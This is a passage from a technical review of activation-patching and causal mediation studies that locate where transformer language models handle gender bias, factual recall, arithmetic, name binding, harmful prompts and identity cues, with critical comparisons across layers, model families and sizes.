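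The score is high partly because of how the backup heads were chosen. Researchers removed the three main heads and then picked heads with an effect above 2%, so a method that looks for effects after the same removal has an advantage. The method also requires knowing the main heads in advance.

The eight backup heads also behave differently from one another. Four of them resemble the main name-copying heads, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the main three, the effects of three of those four barely changed. These three therefore look more like additional heads that are always active than like backups. Other backup heads did respond to the removal. The total indirect effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of L11H2 went from −0.36 to +0.24.

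### Searching for sets instead of single heads

Testing every possible set of heads would reveal all interactions between them, but even GPT-2 small has 2^144 sets. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a search method, JuntaLearner, that tests only a sample.

The method gives each head an adjustable number that sets how likely it is to be chosen. It draws sets of heads, replaces their outputs with values from corrupted prompts, and measures the damage. It then adjusts the numbers so that sets whose replacement does more damage become more likely to be drawn. The sets shrink during training, and in GPT-2 small they go from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. The large sets can expose effects that appear only when several heads are replaced together, and the small ones help distinguish the heads within a set.

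The method can also hold some later heads at their clean values while it patches a set. The idea comes from a philosophical puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown, so a simple comparison would suggest that her throw made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

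Holding backups fixed has the same effect in the names task. It raised the total indirect effect of the main name-copying heads from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered that of the backup heads as a group from 0.74 to 0.60.

The researchers tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B). The table gives the average of three scores. The first is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the selected heads are removed. The second is the share that remains when all the other heads are removed. The third is the first score minus the damage to other tasks. Each score is an average over sets of heads of different sizes, with extra weight given to small sets.

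| Ranking method | Lost without the selected heads | Kept with only the selected heads | Loss specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single total indirect effects, with sign | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Single total indirect effects, absolute size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

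With one setting per model, the new method is hardly better than ranking single heads by their total indirect effects. The larger gains in the first row come from choosing the best-scoring settings for each task, which probably overstates the method's advantage. Accounting for the sign of each effect matters more than accounting for interactions, because a ranking by absolute size mixes heads that support the behaviour with heads that oppose it.

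Holding later heads fixed did not reliably help either. When JuntaLearner held all eligible later heads fixed, all three scores fell in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, the loss became more specific to the task, but the other two scores fell. Starting with large sets of heads improved the scores in all three models compared with training on single heads throughout.

The method saves time on large models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the search took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing each head separately. On the two smaller models, the search was slower than testing each head separately.

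These results suggest that interactions can greatly distort a single head's score, so signed single effects are not a reliable measure of what a particular head contributes. Ranking heads by these effects is still often a reliable way to choose a short list of heads that disrupt a task.

### What it means that a few components are enough

If everything else in GPT-2 small keeps its value from the original prompt, changing ten heads moves the output as far as changing all the heads, and changing about 4% of the neurons moves it as far as changing all the neurons. These results show that the selected components are sufficient, and they rule out the possibility that most heads or neurons must change together to affect the pronoun prediction.

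The remaining components may still affect the behaviour. The full effect is the net result of components that push in opposite directions, so a small set can match it while leaving out contributions on both sides. A group of components can also change from helping to hindering when the rest of the model changes, as the 118 heads outside the names circuit did.

The sufficient set need not be unique either. When the changed word is the last in the prompt, its whole vector at any layer is enough, so GPT-2 small has 13 separate sufficient sets of 768 neurons. Top-k selection can also miss a smaller set, so the 4% is an upper limit on the share of neurons needed, not the share the model uses.

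Sufficiency also does not show that the model depends on the selected components. In the invented model where one head is enough, P can produce the whole effect, but removing it changes nothing. A test for dependence in the gender study would run the changed prompt with the selected components restored to their original values.

The ten heads might well pass this test, because the two directions of patching nearly agree for single heads on Winobias. It is less clear whether the neurons would, because Vig and colleagues compared the two directions only for heads. About six in seven neurons in the embedding and first layer are outside the selected 4%, so they would keep their values from "man", and the model might still prefer "he".

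## Layer profiles for facts, arithmetic, names and other tasks

Research on factual recall led to a more general, three-stage description of how information moves through a language model. Components in the lower layers build information at the relevant word (the source). Attention heads in the middle layers copy it to the last position (the transfer). Components in the upper layers then turn it into an answer (the readout).

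Part of this order would appear in any left-to-right transformer, but training determines how far up in the layers the transfer happens, which components carry it out and how many there are.

### Facts and the early site

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, which made the right answer much less likely, and then restored one internal value at a time. Restoring values helped most at an early site on the last token of the subject, where MLP blocks mattered most, and at a late site on the last token of the prompt.

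In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues described the steps in between. On their account, MLP blocks in the lower layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the fact needed to complete the prompt.

In Zhang and Nanda's version of the noise experiment, the early site was a third of the way up GPT-2 XL, whereas the neurons' effects in the gender study peaked at the very bottom of the network.

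The length of the subject is one reason to expect layer profiles to differ. A profession such as "nurse" is a single token, so swapping the word changes only that token's embedding. "Space Needle" is at least two tokens, and restoring the embedding of the last one leaves the noise on "Space", so the effect at the embedding can start well below the total effect. It can rise once heads in the lower layers have brought information from "Space" to the last subject token, and it falls again after other heads have moved that information to later tokens.

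Another difference is that Zhang and Nanda restored five MLP blocks at a time, which makes the peak harder to locate, while Vig and colleagues patched single coordinates. A model also has to retrieve a fact about the Space Needle, whereas the association between "nurse" and "she" may already be in the embedding.

### Arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) applied causal mediation analysis to arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They found that attention carries information about the numbers from their positions to the last token, where MLP blocks produce the result. Attention also carries information to the last token when a model recalls a fact, but in that case the important MLP blocks come before the transfer. A model can retrieve a fact about a subject that early, but it can't add two numbers until it has brought them together.

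*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) includes a much smaller version of this task. The researchers trained a model with two layers and one attention head per layer on sequences such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,". The model has to work out that the second number in each pair is 4 higher than the first and answer "6". Probes showed that the model's vectors separated different offsets after layer 2's attention block and that the answer was available after that layer's MLP block.

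To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers averaged the attention output for each offset, then blended the averages for the smallest and largest offsets. The blends shifted the model's answers to the offsets in between, and the expected number was almost always among its top three predictions. The model therefore uses the offset that its attention block computes. The order of the two steps is weaker evidence for a general pattern, because attention comes before the MLP block in every layer and this model has only two layers.

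### A country that the prompt never names

The same researchers tested whether a large model takes an intermediate step when it solves a two-hop puzzle, such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", where the answer is "Ottawa". The prompt never mentions Canada, so the model could either identify the country first or go straight from the city to the capital.

They patched the outputs of attention heads at the last token of Gemma-2-27B, two heads at a time. The trick was to copy values between puzzles with different kinds of answer:

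1. Run a puzzle that asks for the calling code of a university's country, where the hidden country is Switzerland. The right answer is "41".
2. Run a puzzle that asks for the capital of a city's country, where the hidden country is the United Kingdom. The right answer is "London".
3. Run the second puzzle again with a pair of heads set to their outputs from the first, and check how the model ranks "Bern".

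The patch would push the model towards "41" if the heads carried the finished answer, and towards "Bern", the answer to neither puzzle, if they carried the country. Patching one pair of heads in layer 24 pushed the model towards the capital. In one set of tests with 20 examples per prompt, it made the other country's capital the model's first choice more than 40% of the time. The capital was in the top ten in at least 73% of cases, although its rank without patching was typically in the hundreds or thousands.

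Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to the type of answer, such as a capital or a calling code. The MLP blocks with a noticeable effect at the last token were also after layer 24 and responded mainly to answer type.

This is good evidence that the model represents the country before it produces the capital. Gemma-2-27B has 46 layers and the researchers appear to count from 0, so the pair of heads in layer 24 is just over halfway up. They patched only the last token, so the experiment does not show where the model connects "Oshawa" with Canada. These heads may only retrieve a country that earlier components identified at the city's position.

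The strength of the effect also depends on the prompt. With only two examples, patching the same heads had little influence, and in about 30% of cases the other country's capital stayed at a rank of around 1,000 or worse. The heads already distinguished countries to some extent, but the researchers suggest that two examples were too few for the model to start using this information.

### Binding in the first layer

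Attention heads before the middle layers can also transfer useful information. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture to link names with attributes. A prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" requires the answer "friendly". The training data consisted of arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the models could not rely on knowledge of particular names.

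Li and Webb tested two steps by copying head outputs at the last position from this prompt into two altered ones.

| Prompt that receives the patch | Normal answer | Answer after patching | What the patched head carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob tall Alice friendly Alice | friendly | tall | the place of the pair (first or second) |
| Alice tall Bob friendly Alice | tall | friendly | the attribute itself |

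In the first row, both prompts have the same answer and end in the same word, so a head that carries "friendly" would change nothing. A head that carries "first pair" would make the model pick Bob's attribute. Only two heads had a strong effect of this kind, both in layer 0, the lowest layer.

In the second row, Alice's pair stays in the same place and only the attributes are swapped. The effects were spread over layers 2 to 6 and peaked at a head in layer 5. Patching at the attributes' positions also had a large effect in layer 0, as expected, since those are the words that changed.

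The first step can happen so early because it probably needs little preparation. The name at the end is identical to an earlier word, so a first-layer head can find the match by comparing embeddings. GPT-2 also adds information about position to every embedding, so the head can immediately identify which pair the name belongs to. Retrieving the attribute depends on this step, so it has to come later.

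The stages therefore occur in the same order as in the three-stage account, but at different depths. The transfer begins in the lowest layer, and the main effects end just past the middle of the model. Unlike a general language model, this one had to learn only one short task, so it may not have needed its upper layers.

### When the data change the mechanism

Li and Webb also studied a task in which the model must infer a rule from one example. After "dog cat cat sun map", the answer is "map", because the example "dog cat cat" repeats its second word. If the example is "dog cat dog" instead, the answer is "sun".

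For this task, Li and Webb patched head outputs between examples with different rules but the same third word, so a difference in that word could not explain an effect at its position. Three heads in what they call the first layer carried the rule at that position. These heads attended from the third word to the earlier word that matched it.

They then used probes to follow the two query words at the last position. In layers 0 to 4, a probe could distinguish the first word from the second, whatever the rule. From layer 7 on, it could identify which word was the answer. The change happened in layers 5 and 6, around the middle of the 12 layers. This looks like the three-stage account, with an early source, a change in the middle and an answer in the upper layers, although the evidence for the later part comes only from probes.

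The experiment also shows that models with the same architecture can learn different mechanisms for the same task. Li and Webb varied how much of the vocabulary had a fixed role in training, such as words that only appeared first. They then swapped the average internal vectors for the two rules at the third word, in all layers together, and counted how often the model gave the answer for the other rule. This happened in 98% of cases when no words had a fixed role, but almost never when all of them did. Every model had near-perfect accuracy on new prompts of the kind it was trained on.

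The amount of training also mattered. With a vocabulary of only 50 words, the swap had no effect when the model first reached 95% accuracy. It started to work only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A layer profile taken at the earlier point could have looked quite different, even though the model solved the task at both points.

Attention was not necessary either. A network made only of MLP blocks, which receives all the words in one long vector, also responded to the swap in every case. Such a network has no separate positions to transfer information between. The tasks therefore don't require the transfer stage that transformers use to solve them.

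### Names and a chain of transfers

In the sentences about John and Mary, the transfer takes several steps, from detecting the repeated name to copying the right one. These steps happen in different layers of GPT-2 small, so a single "transfer stage" would span much of the model.

The step that stands out depends on the measure. The heads with the largest indirect effects are 83% to 92% of the way up through the model's layers, which is late for heads that move information. But the heads with the largest total indirect effects are in lower layers.

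In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the behaviour in this task different sets of heads restore. Their reference set of seven heads in layers 7 to 9 restored only 11.7% of the logit difference. A set of 30 heads restored 41%, compared with 23% for 30 random heads.

However, they chose the 30 heads with a search system, not for their causal effect. The system matched a written query to descriptions of each head, based on statistics such as where it attends. Another set of 30 might restore much more. The researchers say the experiment shows an overlap with the known circuit, not that each retrieved head matters.

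The 11.7% is hard to reconcile with the results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. When they restored only the name-copying head L9H9, the logit difference rose by 2.575, about 70% of the drop they saw when they replaced all 144 heads. L9H9 is probably one of the seven heads that Chouman and colleagues call name movers. But they used *path patching*, which sends a changed value along selected routes only, and they may have used different corrupted prompts. A percentage of restored behaviour from one such experiment doesn't apply to another.

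### Harmful text and the late layers

Experiments on harmful text look like a clear exception to an early peak. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) tested six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differ in a few words, such as a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book, then ran the harmful prompt with internal values from the harmless one.

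Their measure compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

indirect effect = distance(harmful, harmless) − distance(patched, harmless)

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary, so it lies between 0 and 2. If the harmful and harmless runs are 1.2 apart and patching reduces this to 0.9, the indirect effect is 0.3.

In all six models, effects were close to zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the final one. For the bomb and book prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the effect was 0.11 in layer 20, 0.26 in layer 22, 0.13 in layer 24 and −0.08 in layer 27, the last. MLP blocks had larger effects than attention blocks. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLP blocks produce the harmful content and a signal that the final layer uses to determine whether the model complies.

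The profile doesn't fit their statement that they replaced all the hidden states of a layer. If they had done so at every position, every later layer would have computed exactly what it computes for the harmless prompt. The output would have matched the harmless run whichever layer they replaced, and the profile would have been flat at its maximum. They probably replaced something narrower, such as what each layer adds to the residual stream, but we can't compare this profile with the others without knowing what they replaced.

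The negative value in the final layer is also ambiguous, because the measure gives the output's distance from the harmless run but not the direction in which it moved. A patch that pushes the model towards nonsense increases this distance and counts as a negative effect, as does one that makes harmful text more likely. Ganguli and Moraffah suspect that patching the final layer causes the distribution to collapse.

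The experiment may not measure harmfulness. The model's most likely next token after the bomb prompt was "calor", and patching layer 22 changed it to "shelter", but neither looks like the start of a tutorial or a refusal. Replacing "bomb" with "book" also changes the topic, and a swap between two harmless topics, such as books and cakes, might produce a similar curve.

### Cues about a user's identity

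Language models also adjust their answers to hints about who the user is. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied this in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, using pairs of conversations that ended in a request for five films. In one conversation of each pair, the user's messages contained cues associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a reference to a holiday, and in the other they were neutral. The researchers tested 50 pairs for each of nine groups, in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

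To find the layers involved, they ran the neutral conversation and replaced the vector at the last token, after the attention block of one layer, with its value from the conversation with cues. They scored each layer by the share of the difference that this recovered:

share recovered = 1 − distance(patched, cued) / distance(neutral, cued)

Yan and colleagues also add a small constant to the denominator for stability. If the two conversations' next-token distributions are 0.20 apart, and patching a layer reduces the distance from the cued distribution to 0.05, the layer's score is 0.75. They set negative scores to zero, so a layer that works against the effect would get the same score as one that has no effect.

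If this patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last token, the score must be 1 in the top layer, so ranking layers by this score would favour the upper ones in any model. The ranking would show that information about the cue has reached the last token, but not where the model connected the cue with an identity.

The layers that Yan and colleagues selected don't quite follow this pattern. They kept the ten highest-scoring layers for each group. If scores rose steadily towards the top, every group would have the same ten, but combining the sets for two kinds of identity gave 12 to 26 different layers. Either many layers had nearly equal scores, which would make their order mostly noise, or the patch did not replace the full stream. Yan and colleagues do not list the layers, so their result doesn't show a peak to compare with other tasks.

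The selected layers contain information about how strongly the model adapts. Yan and colleagues measured how far the cue moved the internal vector and averaged this distance over the ten layers. For cues associated with Black users, the average correlated with the change in recommended films at 0.49 to 0.82, depending on the model. For cues associated with white users, the recommendations did not change significantly in any model, and the correlation was at most 0.34.

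When one conversation contained two cues, a weighted sum of the internal changes from each cue alone reproduced much of the internal change from both together. The model's recommendations, however, changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each cue alone. A larger internal effect therefore does not produce a proportionally larger effect on the answer.

### Comparing the depths

The table lists the strongest layers in each experiment. Where researchers number layers from 0, we count layer 0 as the first layer when calculating relative depth, so layer 5 of 12 has a depth of 6 / 12 = 0.50. The table omits arithmetic because the model in that experiment has only two layers, so relative depth means little.

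| Task | Study | Model and number of layers | What the researchers patched | Strongest layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped pronoun | Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 | single neurons at the noun | embedding and layer 1 | 0 to 0.08 |
| Pronoun with two people | Vig and colleagues | four GPT-2 models, 12 to 48 | attention weights at the pronoun | layers 4 to 17, depending on the model | 0.25 to 0.44 |
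| Stereotyped pronoun | Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 | head outputs at the last token | mainly the last four | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Factual recall | Zhang and Nanda | GPT-2 XL, 48 | five MLP blocks at the subject | around 16 | 0.33 |
| Names, indirect effect | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 | head outputs | 9 and 10, from 0 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Names, total indirect effect | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 | head outputs | 3 to 8, from 0 | 0.33 to 0.75 |
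| Unnamed country | *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* | Gemma-2-27B, 46 | pairs of head outputs at the last token | 24, from 0 | 0.54 |
| Binding, place of the pair | Li and Webb | GPT-2 small design, 12 | head outputs at the last token | 0, from 0 | 0.08 |
| Binding, attribute | Li and Webb | GPT-2 small design, 12 | head outputs at the last token | 2 to 6, from 0 | 0.25 to 0.58 |
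| Harmful text, one prompt pair | Ganguli and Moraffah | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 28 | a layer's values, details unclear | 22, from 0 | 0.82 |
| Identity cues | Yan and colleagues | five models, 32 to 40 | vector after attention at the last token | not listed | – |

The three-stage account fits factual recall best, as expected, since it comes from work on that task. The unnamed-country puzzle also fits, as far as the researchers tested it. The transfer happens near the middle layers, and the model chooses the answer type mostly in the layers above the transfer. Arithmetic follows the same order, but most of the computation happens after the transfer.

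"Middle transfer" is not a reliable rule. The names task fits it only loosely, because the transfer takes several steps and the last is close to the top. The key heads for subject-verb agreement are also late, at a relative depth of 0.78 in Gemma 2B and 0.88 in pythia-1b. For binding, the first transfer happens in the lowest layer.

The profiles for harmful text and identity cues are weak evidence for or against the account. The high values for harmful text may reflect a late readout, but the experiment does not establish what was patched or whether the effect concerns harm. The experiment on identity cues covered only the last token, where information about earlier words has to arrive eventually.

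The lower-middle heads from the gender study are hard to compare with the other rows in the table because no other experiment copied attention weights alone. Five rows on other tasks come from head outputs, at depths from 0.08 to 0.92. The gender study's range of 0.25 to 0.44 could be typical of heads that determine where the model attends, or specific to sentences with two people.

How much processing a task needs may explain some of the variation. A head can move information only after lower layers have made it available, which takes almost no processing for a repeated name and more for a fact about a landmark. But this determines only the earliest layer where a head could do the job. Whether a noun is singular or plural is usually visible in the word itself, yet the heads that carry this information in Gemma 2B and pythia-1b are far above the middle layers.

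### Few components in different places

Across these tasks, it is more common for a few heads to matter most than for those heads to be in any particular layers. Gemma-2-27B has 1,472 attention heads, and patching two of them was often enough to switch the model from one country to another. Two of 144 heads stood out in the first step of binding. In the gender experiment by Chintam and colleagues, a few heads in the last third of the model mattered most, and none of these three groups of heads is in the lower-middle layers.

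Within a single task, one step can be much sparser than the next. In the binding model, two heads find the right pair, but retrieving the attribute involves five layers. In the names task, a few heads have very large indirect effects, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads outside the known circuit also matter.

For harmful text, the evidence suggests that many neurons are involved, although Ganguli and Moraffah conclude from it that a very sparse set is responsible. They divided the coordinates of each MLP block's output into small groups and patched one group at a time. The effects were on the order of 0.0001, and most models had no significant peak in any layer. If a very sparse set were responsible, at least a few groups should have had large effects, unless those neurons work only in combination. Many small effects are what one would expect if the behaviour were spread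 over many neurons. Telling these possibilities apart would require patching larger and larger sets together, as Vig and colleagues did for gender bias.

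## How the profiles change with model family, size and language

Studies of different tasks usually test different models too, so either the task or the model could explain why the layers with the strongest effects differ. A few comparisons on gender bias, subject-verb agreement and factual recall keep the task fixed and vary the model.

### Gender bias outside GPT-2

Vig and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment on five more models. Two, Transformer-XL and XLNet, process text from left to right. The other three are masked models: BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT) and RoBERTa (BERT's design with a different training procedure).

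In the two left-to-right models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, a few attention heads again had much larger indirect effects on Winobias than the rest. Vig and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers had found a head in BERT whose attention predicts coreference. It is in layer 5 of 12, the same layer as the strongest head in GPT-2 small, although the researchers found it by observing attention, without an intervention.

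The results for neurons did not replicate as well. None of the five models has GPT-2's sharp drop after the embeddings. In four of them, the effects decline more or less gradually to zero, and in Transformer-XL they rise steadily over the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues write that they have no compelling theory for these differences.

As with agreement, the architecture explains why the effects end at zero but not why they rise in Transformer-XL. The rise probably reflects how the effect is distributed among individual neurons.

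The size of the total effect also differs greatly between models, which makes the curves harder to compare. The table gives the averages on both kinds of prompt.

| Model | Winobias | Professions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 112.28 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.36 | 36.17 |
| XLNet base | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| XLNet large | 1.14 | – |
| DistilBERT | 0.19 | 16.28 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 3.68 |
| BERT large | 0.30 | 1.78 |
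| RoBERTa base | 0.46 | 29.63 |
| RoBERTa large | 1.03 | 1.79 |

Changing the profession multiplies the odds of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by about 113 in GPT-2 small but by only 1.73 in XLNet base. On a log scale, the effect in XLNet is about a ninth as large. A flatter curve in such a model may just mean there is little effect to trace. Some of the new models also varied much more between prompts than GPT-2 did.

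Vig and colleagues report that larger versions of a model tend to have larger total effects. This is true of the Winobias results, but on the Professions prompts the total effect is smaller in BERT large than in BERT base, and about 17 times smaller in RoBERTa large than in RoBERTa base.

### Scoring a two-word answer in BERT

The head results for the masked models depend on how the researchers score the answers. GPT-2 can score "was caring" one word at a time, but BERT predicts a word only where the text contains a mask, and there are several ways to place the masks. Vig and colleagues tried three:

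1. Score "was" with no word after it, then score "caring" after "was".
2. Score "was" with "caring" already visible after it, then score "caring" after "was".
3. Score "was" with a second mask after it, then score "caring" after "was".

Vig and colleagues ran each version with and without the markers BERT normally receives at the start and end of a text, giving six schemes. In BERT large, the effects were concentrated in a few heads under one scheme and spread out under another. They suspect scoring is the reason the masked models agree less well with GPT-2.

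The first and third versions should give identical odds for pairs such as "was caring" and "was screaming", because the probability of "was" cancels out, as it does in GPT-2. In the second version that probability does not cancel, because a different word follows the mask each time.

In BERT large, the markers change the total effect more than the placement of the masks does. On Winobias, the total effect is 0.74 to 0.95 without the markers and 0.30 to 0.43 with them. BERT's training texts contained these markers, so the results with them are probably closer to its normal behaviour.

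Scoring may not be the only cause. BERT reads in both directions, so changing "she" to "he" also changes the vectors at "nurse" and "farmer", which stay the same in GPT-2.

### Lower peaks in larger models

Finlayson and colleagues compared five sizes of GPT-2 on subject-verb agreement. For each sentence structure, the curves had a similar shape at all sizes, but in larger models the peaks were lower and the effect was spread over more layers. The total effects, which measure how strongly a model prefers the right verb form, did not grow consistently with size. They conclude that smaller models concentrate their knowledge of agreement in fewer neurons.

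A lower peak does not by itself show that a larger share of the neurons is involved. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates per layer and GPT-2 XL has 1,600. Suppose the subject's vector has an effect of 7.6 in log-odds in both models, and 5% of its coordinates contribute equally to it. Then 38 coordinates contribute 0.2 each in GPT-2 small, and 80 contribute 0.095 each in GPT-2 XL. The peak is about half as high in the larger model, even though the share of neurons is the same.

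The wider spread over layers is ambiguous for a similar reason. A peak that covers a quarter of the model's depth spans three layers in GPT-2 small and 12 in GPT-2 XL, so it would look much broader in the larger model when plotted against layer number, even though its relative width would be the same.

The gender study has a similar pattern. The average single-neuron effect is 0.0013 in the distilled model, 0.0004 in GPT-2 small and 0.00004 in GPT-2 XL. It falls about 11-fold from small to XL, while the joint effect doubles. Wider vectors account for only a factor of about two in this drop. The rest may come from the many upper layers where the noun no longer matters, or from neurons that have an effect mainly in combination.

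Vig and colleagues report the 4% figure for neurons only in GPT-2 small. Finding out whether larger models are less sparse would require patching growing sets of neurons in models of each size. They did compare sizes for attention heads, and the share needed hardly changed.

### Agreement in five languages

Mueller and colleagues ran their agreement experiment in five languages, with up to 200 sentences per structure. The curves for a given structure looked very similar across languages within multilingual BERT and within XGLM, but varied more between monolingual models.

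Despite this similarity, a multilingual model can use different neurons for different languages. In XGLM, the 30 strongest neurons for English and French overlapped more than chance would predict, but most were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, most overlaps between languages were not significant.

The differences between the single-language models may not be due to language either. These models were trained separately on different data, and the French one follows RoBERTa's design instead of BERT's. In Pythia, even runs that differed only in their random seed had different agreement heads. Separating the effect of language from that of the training run would take several models for each language.

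Mueller and colleagues also measured sparsity by patching growing sets of top-ranked neurons. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of neurons needed to match the total effect, and the second is the percentage at which the joint effect is largest. All figures are for sentences where the verb directly follows its subject.

| Model | English | French | German | Dutch | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
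| Masked model for one language | 1.0 / 5.8 | 6.7 / 10.6 | 1.0 / 8.7 | 1.0 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 4.8 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.0 / 8.7 | 3.8 / 29.8 | 1.0 / 6.7 | 1.0 / 2.9 | – |
| XGLM | 4.5 / 16.5 | 3.5 / 24.0 | 1.5 / 18.0 | 0.5 / 37.5 | – |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 17.5 / 25.0 | – | – | – | – |

Many of the values are 1.0 because Mueller and colleagues added neurons to the BERT models in groups of 96, about 1% of the total, and so could not measure a smaller share. The total effect in multilingual BERT is also often close to zero, because many neurons weakly favour the wrong verb form. The best subset for this structure has an effect of about 340. Matching a total effect near zero takes hardly any neurons, so a low first number is weak evidence of sparsity.

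Mueller and colleagues therefore also compare the second numbers, which are usually lower for masked models than for left-to-right ones. They conclude that masked models encode agreement more sparsely, except in French. They found no consistent difference between multilingual and single-language models, though they had expected the multilingual ones to be sparser.

The 17.5% figure for GPT-2 is not the smallest share that works, because the subject's embedding alone is enough and makes up only 4% of the model's neurons. Ranking neurons by their individual effects missed this smaller set. Differences between models in this table may therefore reflect how well the ranking works in each model rather than how many neurons each one needs.

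Sentence structure also affects how sparse a model looks. When a relative clause separates subject and verb, XGLM does not look sparse, because nearly every group of neurons added increases the joint effect.

### Factual recall in GPT, Llama and Qwen

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares factual recall in 17 models, including more recent ones. They are five GPT models, three of Meta's Llama models, five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and four "distilled" DeepSeek models. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models further on the output of its own model, R1.

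Choe and colleagues used 100 prompts that each model completed correctly. Like Meng and colleagues, they added noise to the subject and restored attention or MLP outputs at its last token. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLP blocks had the strongest effects, as in the original work on GPT. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on Qwen, early attention blocks also had strong effects.

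In the second test, the researchers restored the hidden state, then reset either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs to their noisy values in the layers where that type of block had its most concentrated effects. The table shows the share of the indirect effect that disappeared.

| Model | Attention set back | MLP set back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
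| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

This seems to contradict the first test, because attention matters least in the two models where restoring it had helped. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. Alternatively, early attention in Qwen may pass information to MLP blocks, which then do much of the computation. Restoring attention would then help, while disabling the MLP blocks would still remove most of the effect.

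In a third test, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. They counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing early attention outputs lowered this count substantially in most Qwen models, but also in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and the results for one DeepSeek model were inconsistent. These results also call for caution because a block may never output zero in normal use.

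Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts mainly in early attention layers, but the evidence better supports the weaker claim that attention contributes alongside MLP blocks. Their appendix also describes the restoration results for Qwen this way. Either way, the important layers are early in every family, and the families differ in which type of block matters.

The researchers could not find the cause of this difference. Qwen's pattern remained when they used only single-token subjects. MLP size, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not explain the difference either. For example, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have MLP blocks of similar width (14,336 and 13,824 hidden units) but different patterns.

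The distilled DeepSeek models mostly resemble the models they came from, which suggests that further training leaves this part of the profile largely intact. This resemblance also means the 17 models are not 17 independent tests.

### A model without attention

Mamba is a language model with no attention heads or MLP blocks. Each block carries information forward from earlier words through a running state and uses a gate to control what passes through. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

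They took 400 facts and swapped the subject, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about which sport he played. They then restored one vector at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

indirect effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the probability of the right answer, "basketball", so a value of 1 means full recovery. As in transformers, the effects had an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the last token of the prompt. Restoring the vector at the last subject token helped up to layer 46 but hardly helped above it. At the last token of the prompt, the effect jumped to 1 after layer 46.

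The architecture determines the two ends of these curves but not the abrupt change after layer 46. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the division between lower and upper layers is even sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

Similar layer profiles can come from quite different components. In Pythia, the outputs of MLP blocks matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. Mamba has no component that specialises in this early site. The output of its whole block matters at both sites, and restoring the part that carries information between words matters mainly at the end.

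### How far relative depth makes models comparable

The best evidence for comparing models by relative depth comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, and measured how well the vectors in the smaller model predicted those in the larger one:

error = length of (actual vector − predicted vector) / length of actual vector

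The smaller model has 28 layers and the larger one 48, so one map for each pair of layers makes 1,344 maps. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 7 of the smaller model would correspond roughly to layer 12 of the larger one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model does much the same computation in smaller steps.

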